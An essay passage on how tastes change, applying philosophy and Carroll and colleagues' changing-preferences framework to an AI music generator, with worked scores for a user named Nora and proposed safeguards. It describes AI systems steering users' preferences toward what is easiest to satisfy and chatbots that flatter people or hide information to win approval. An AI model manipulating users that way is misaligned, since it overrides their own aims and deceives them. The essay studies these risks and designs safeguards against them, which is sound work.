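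Burke, in *Essay On Taste*, takes natural liking as the standard instead. Everyone finds sugar sweet and pleasant, he writes, and a man who has come to prefer tobacco still knows that it isn't sweet and that he likes it only out of habit. Someone who enjoys opium more than honey would still choose honey over an unfamiliar bitter drug. An acquired liking is therefore a narrow exception, and the rest of a person's natural taste stays the same. Burke doesn't think learning changes taste either. A novice may admire a barber's dummy head because it looks human and later prefer a fine statue, but he enjoys the resemblance both times. Stigler and Becker similarly argue that tastes stay fixed while skill grows.

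Burke's standard is plausible for sweet and bitter flavors but hard to apply to music, since Nora's liking for pop also came from years of hearing it. Arielli cites Montesquieu's opposing view, that natural and acquired taste continually change each other. Acquired likings may also spread further than Burke thought. Students in Gordon and Holyoak's study came to like new letter strings that resembled familiar ones, though the same may not be true of drugs and food.

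Better judgment can also reduce enjoyment. Burke despaired of ever enjoying the greatest works as much as he had enjoyed pieces in his youth that he later considered trifling. A system that improved Nora's judgment might leave her enjoying music less.

### Acquiring a taste on purpose

In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Melchionne described an acquired taste as one that a person forms intentionally rather than discovers. He considered acquiring tastes a normal part of developing taste, but thought it allowed self-deception and could distort a person's taste if she relied on it too much. For example, someone who wants to be the kind of person who loves jazz might convince herself that she loves it.

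The philosopher Peter Goldie used the term "aesthetic bootstrapping" for acting as if one already had the taste one wants. According to Arielli, a person may do this because they sincerely want to appreciate something new or because they want to appear sophisticated. Critics object that a taste acquired for outside reasons will change when those reasons do. In Nora's case, we could check whether she still plays jazz after the flatmate moves out. Even if she stops, she may have really enjoyed it before then, whatever her motive.

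In *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste*, Arielli (2016) argues that a person's supposed true self is partly a product of outside influences, because biology, upbringing and the media shape what people like, often without their noticing. He therefore doubts the assumption, common in worries about self-deception, that people have true tastes and betray them by changing them. He proposes asking whether a person has reflected on her tastes instead of whether they are authentic. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that people may prefer bridge to poetry but think it better to prefer poetry. On Arielli's view, a taste that Nora has thought about and wants is more her own than one she picked up without noticing.

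One of Arielli's own examples suggests that reflection is not enough. An admirer of "degenerate art" in Nazi Germany might hide her taste, grow tired of hiding it, and eventually lose it. She could have thought carefully about the change and wanted it, but only because she was afraid. A generator could influence a person's reflection too. If it calls jazz sophisticated whenever it plays some, Nora may start wanting to like jazz for that reason.

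Criticizing the origin of a taste also has limits. Nguyen, in *Debunking Taste*, discusses arguments such as "You only like jazz because you're a pretentious hipster," which try to discredit a taste by tracing it to something unrelated to artistic value. Nora's liking for pop may have come from whatever the radio played, so a critic could make the same kind of argument about it. So the origin of her taste for jazz doesn't by itself show that a system should serve her earlier taste.

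The philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration fits people who ask for help changing their taste. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) uses the word for a person's own work to acquire new values. She distinguishes it from self-cultivation, in which new skills or habits serve values the person already has. A student who takes a music class only for the grade is not aspiring. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book on the subject, gives the example of an aspiring person who works to stay awake at symphonies because she wants to become someone who enjoys them.

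Nora, who is taking a class to learn to like jazz, can't yet fully see what makes the music worth the effort. *Proleptic Reasons*, a chapter by Callard, argues that effort like hers can be rational even though the reason for it does not follow from her current desires. Many philosophers reject reasons of that kind. They could say that Nora already wants something, such as a closer friendship with her flatmate, and that learning to like jazz is a way to get it. Others could say that the class changes her, rather than that she changes herself. Callard argues that these two descriptions do not cover every case.

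A generator makes this dispute harder to settle because it could produce most of the change in taste itself. Suppose Nora asks for help with jazz, and the system gradually adds richer harmonies to her pop songs until she likes jazz. She gets the taste she wanted with almost no effort, which seems more like a change done to her than aspiration. But a good teacher also starts with easy pieces. If Nora asked for the change, knows how the system is producing it and can stop it at any time, the help seems acceptable even if it doesn't count as aspiration. Changing her taste in the same way without being asked would need a different justification.

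### Preferences that change while a system acts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the question of whose preferences count into mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts repeatedly. It has four parts:

- a set of states, s, that the world can be in
- a set of actions, a, that the system can take
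- a transition function, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores each step

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the planning horizon.

In this standard version, R never changes. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, θ. This includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change both the world and how the person evaluates it. In Nora's case, θ would include her taste weights, w.

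Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see any, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. But if he did become one, he would always want to see them. Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by both sets of preferences. Most people would trust the original Bob, but the equations do not justify that choice. If the same numbers described a man who dislikes music lessons until he has had some, many people would trust his later judgment instead.

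### One listener and eight objectives

Suppose Nora is still young and likes pop. She has told her music generator that she would like to learn to enjoy jazz. The generator can also make soothing electronic loops, which are easy to produce and please anyone who has become used to them. Each month it makes music in one style, and by the next month her taste has moved to it. If the generator is off, her taste stays the same. The table gives invented scores for a month of each option.

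| Nora's current taste | Pop | Jazz | Loops | System off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 5 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Jazz | 2 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| Loops | 3 | −2 | 9 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose. The next table applies them to Nora over six months.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Best plan for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones she has at each moment | Loops |
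| Final reward | The ones she has at the end | Loops |
| Initial reward | The ones she has at the start | Pop |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had at each moment without the system | Pop |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones she has at each moment, if the system does not alter how they develop | Pop |
| Myopic reward | The ones she has now, for the next step only | Pop |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Jazz, if the designer chooses her jazz taste |
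| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Pop, or some mixtures |

With real-time reward, six months of loops score 1 for the first month and 9 for each of the other five, a total of 46. Jazz scores −2 + (5 × 7) = 33, and pop scores 30. The system gives Nora a taste for loops because that taste is the easiest to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize long-term clicks have a similar incentive, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

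Final reward makes the incentive stronger, because it ignores what Nora thought along the way. Loops score 54, jazz 42 and pop 30 by the taste she ends up with. She would honestly say she was happy with the loops, so her approval afterward can't show that the influence was acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge responses after reading them. A chatbot trained this way can score well by flattering people or hiding information from them.

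Optimizing for initial reward keeps Nora on pop. This protects her from the loops but also locks in her old taste, and retraining the model may not help if she has never had a chance to develop a different taste. A system that learns a person's preferences once and then optimizes for them comes close to optimizing for initial reward.

Initial reward can also move people away from their starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man most wants to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one. Nora's request could have a similar result. If her initial scores included 10 extra points for each month of jazz because she wanted to learn to like it, jazz would score 8 a month, more than pop, and the system would keep making jazz even if she never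 came to enjoy it.

The natural shifts reward allows for changes that would have happened without the system. If the flatmate's records would have led Nora to like jazz from the fourth month, the system would make pop for three months and then jazz. But it would not help her develop a taste she wouldn't have developed without it, and it would treat a taste she would have picked up from advertising as natural.

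Constrained real-time reward rules out any policy that changes how a person's preferences develop. It allows the system to make pop here only because Nora's taste stays the same whether she hears pop or nothing. If hearing pop made her like it more, as research on mere exposure suggests it might, the system could not make pop either. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this objective allows is to do nothing.

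Privileged reward can lead Nora to jazz, but the designer has to decide that her jazz taste is the correct one. Her request is one reason to do so. The opinion of the critics Hume describes would be another, but someone else's taste in jazz could be a poor guide to what Nora wants.

ParetoUD avoids choosing among Nora's possible tastes. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, and a policy passes this test if it does at least as well as having no system according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. ParetoUD accepts a passing policy unless another passing policy does better by one set of preferences and no worse by any other. Six months of pop passes, scoring 30 by Nora's pop taste, 12 by her jazz taste and 18 by her loop taste, but six months of jazz fails because it scores −12 by her pop taste. Four months of pop and two of jazz also passes, with scores of 16, 22 and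 8, and ParetoUD gives no reason to choose between this mixture and pop alone. For Bob, only doing nothing passes.

Real-time and final reward have another problem when a system learns from choices, which reveal only differences between scores. Suppose we lower every score in the row for Nora's loop taste by 5, including the score for turning the system off. She would make the same choices, but with real-time reward, six months of loops would now total 1 + (5 × 4) = 21, and jazz would become the best plan with 33. Final reward would switch to jazz too. We can't tell from her choices alone which set of scores is right. Initial reward and ParetoUD avoid this problem because they never compare scores from different tastes.

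### Planning horizons and missing information

Shortening the planning horizon can remove the incentive to change Nora's taste. With real-time reward, pop scores 5 after one month and loops score 1. Both total 10 after two months, and loops lead 19 to 15 after three. A system that plans only one month ahead will therefore keep making pop. But it will also never make jazz, which takes five months to overtake pop (26 to 25).

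Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. A system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change if the person's average long-run score afterward is higher than any policy could achieve without it.

Short horizons are also risky, because clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust future recommendations less. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The best horizon depends on whether the harm from influence would lower later scores, as it eventually does with clickbait but not with Nora's taste for loops, which raises them.

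The model also leaves out part of what Nora asked for, because it scores steps in the world but can't directly score a change from one taste to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting reward functions score such changes. The 10 extra points for jazz are a rough substitute, because the system earns them for making jazz whether or not Nora is coming to like it.

Several of the objectives also depend on knowing what would happen without the system. For Nora, that could mean silence, the flatmate's records or another company's recommendations. If she would otherwise play pop on another service and enjoy it just as much, the generator's pop would add nothing. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence when this comparison is hard to make.

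They conclude that designers must either be very cautious or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They also point out that people help each other in acceptable ways without a settled theory of changing preferences. A company could likewise use practical safeguards without first choosing a perfect objective.

### Asking people about their aims

The simplest safeguard is to ask Nora whether she wants to keep her taste, broaden it or learn to like something new, because the system can't tell this from her choices alone. If she tries jazz and gives it low ratings, she could want the system to stop offering it or still be learning to like it.

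In *A Taste for Habits*, Arielli (2024) notes that a person can consider jazz artistically profound and still enjoy pop more. Someone who says this is not necessarily asking for help changing their taste. Arielli also argues that acquiring a taste takes time and may not go as planned, so even someone who sincerely wants to change may fail.

People may also underestimate how much they will change. Arielli describes a survey of 20,000 people by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach and Daniel Gilbert. Most participants said their tastes had changed in the past but expected their current tastes to last. If Nora sets an aim at twenty, she may not expect to want something else at thirty.

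Melchionne argues in *A New Problem for Aesthetics* that people often misjudge even their present taste. They remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and they have trouble telling whether a reaction came from the work or from their mood. He discusses the philosopher Krista Lawlor's view that people's statements about themselves carry more authority when their behavior matches what they say. For a generator's users, the best behavior to compare is what they play elsewhere, because the generator influences what they play on it.

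An aim can also conflict with a later request. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. With music, the system can usually follow the later request, since an evening of pop does little harm. The system could also give each aim an end date. For example, Nora might ask for two jazz songs a day for two months, and the system would then stop unless she renewed the request.

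Liang and Willemsen's study, in which Spotify users picked a genre to explore, comes closest to testing this safeguard. It showed that people could use such a tool, but it did not show that the tool gave them the lasting taste they wanted.

### Showing and editing the profile

A system could show Nora a description of her taste and let her correct it. She might see that it had recorded a month of her flatmate's requests as her own, and delete them. This protects her from mistakes she can recognize, but not from a gradual change that feels natural to her. If the system has already led her to love loops, she will find "loves loops" accurate and leave it in the description.

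The description could also influence the taste it is supposed to record. A line such as "you are becoming a jazz fan" might pull her ratings toward it, as predicted ratings did in the television experiments. Showing when each entry was added and what evidence supports it would make the entry easier to question.

PRISM-X participants edited their old statements and preferred active methods, which suggests that people would use an editable profile but doesn't show that editing one makes them less open to influence.

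### Reserving room for unfamiliar work

A generator could set aside a fixed share of its output for styles outside the person's profile. This would give Nora the comparisons that Hume considered necessary, and it would let the system detect a new liking that its usual output would never reveal. If her ratings average 7 for familiar songs and 5 for unfamiliar ones, reserving a tenth of the output lowers her overall average from 7 to 6.8. After 160 songs, she will have rated 16 unfamiliar ones. With noise of one point per rating, their average would have a standard error of about a quarter of a point, or about half a point for each style if the 16 songs were split evenly among four styles.

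The reserved songs can pull a person's taste toward whatever styles the designer chooses, much as reference data can in a feedback loop. Choosing the styles at random would make it harder for a company to promote its own favorites. Nora could also set the share of reserved songs herself, or turn them off when she wants only music she knows.

Porcaro and colleagues compared varied electronic music with trance. Their results give some support for using variety to encourage exploration, but no evidence that variety protects a person's existing taste.

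### Checking taste away from the model

A company could also retest its users' taste after a month's break, as in the proposed experiment. Until Nora took the retest, the system could keep her earlier profile alongside the new one instead of treating every recent choice as evidence of a lasting change.

This safeguard is probably the most burdensome. Users would have to give up a service they enjoy and answer extra questions, and the company would lose a month of use. Carroll and colleagues warn that companies' economic incentives often conflict with users' well-being, so an outside researcher might judge the results better than the company would. Porcaro and colleagues showed that researchers can question people after recommendations stop, but they did not use the answers to correct a system.

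Even a lasting change could be one Nora would have rejected at the start. If she still preferred loops after the break, the system could remind her that she had once asked for jazz, show her how much of its output since then had been loops, and let her hear some of each before she decided what it should make next.
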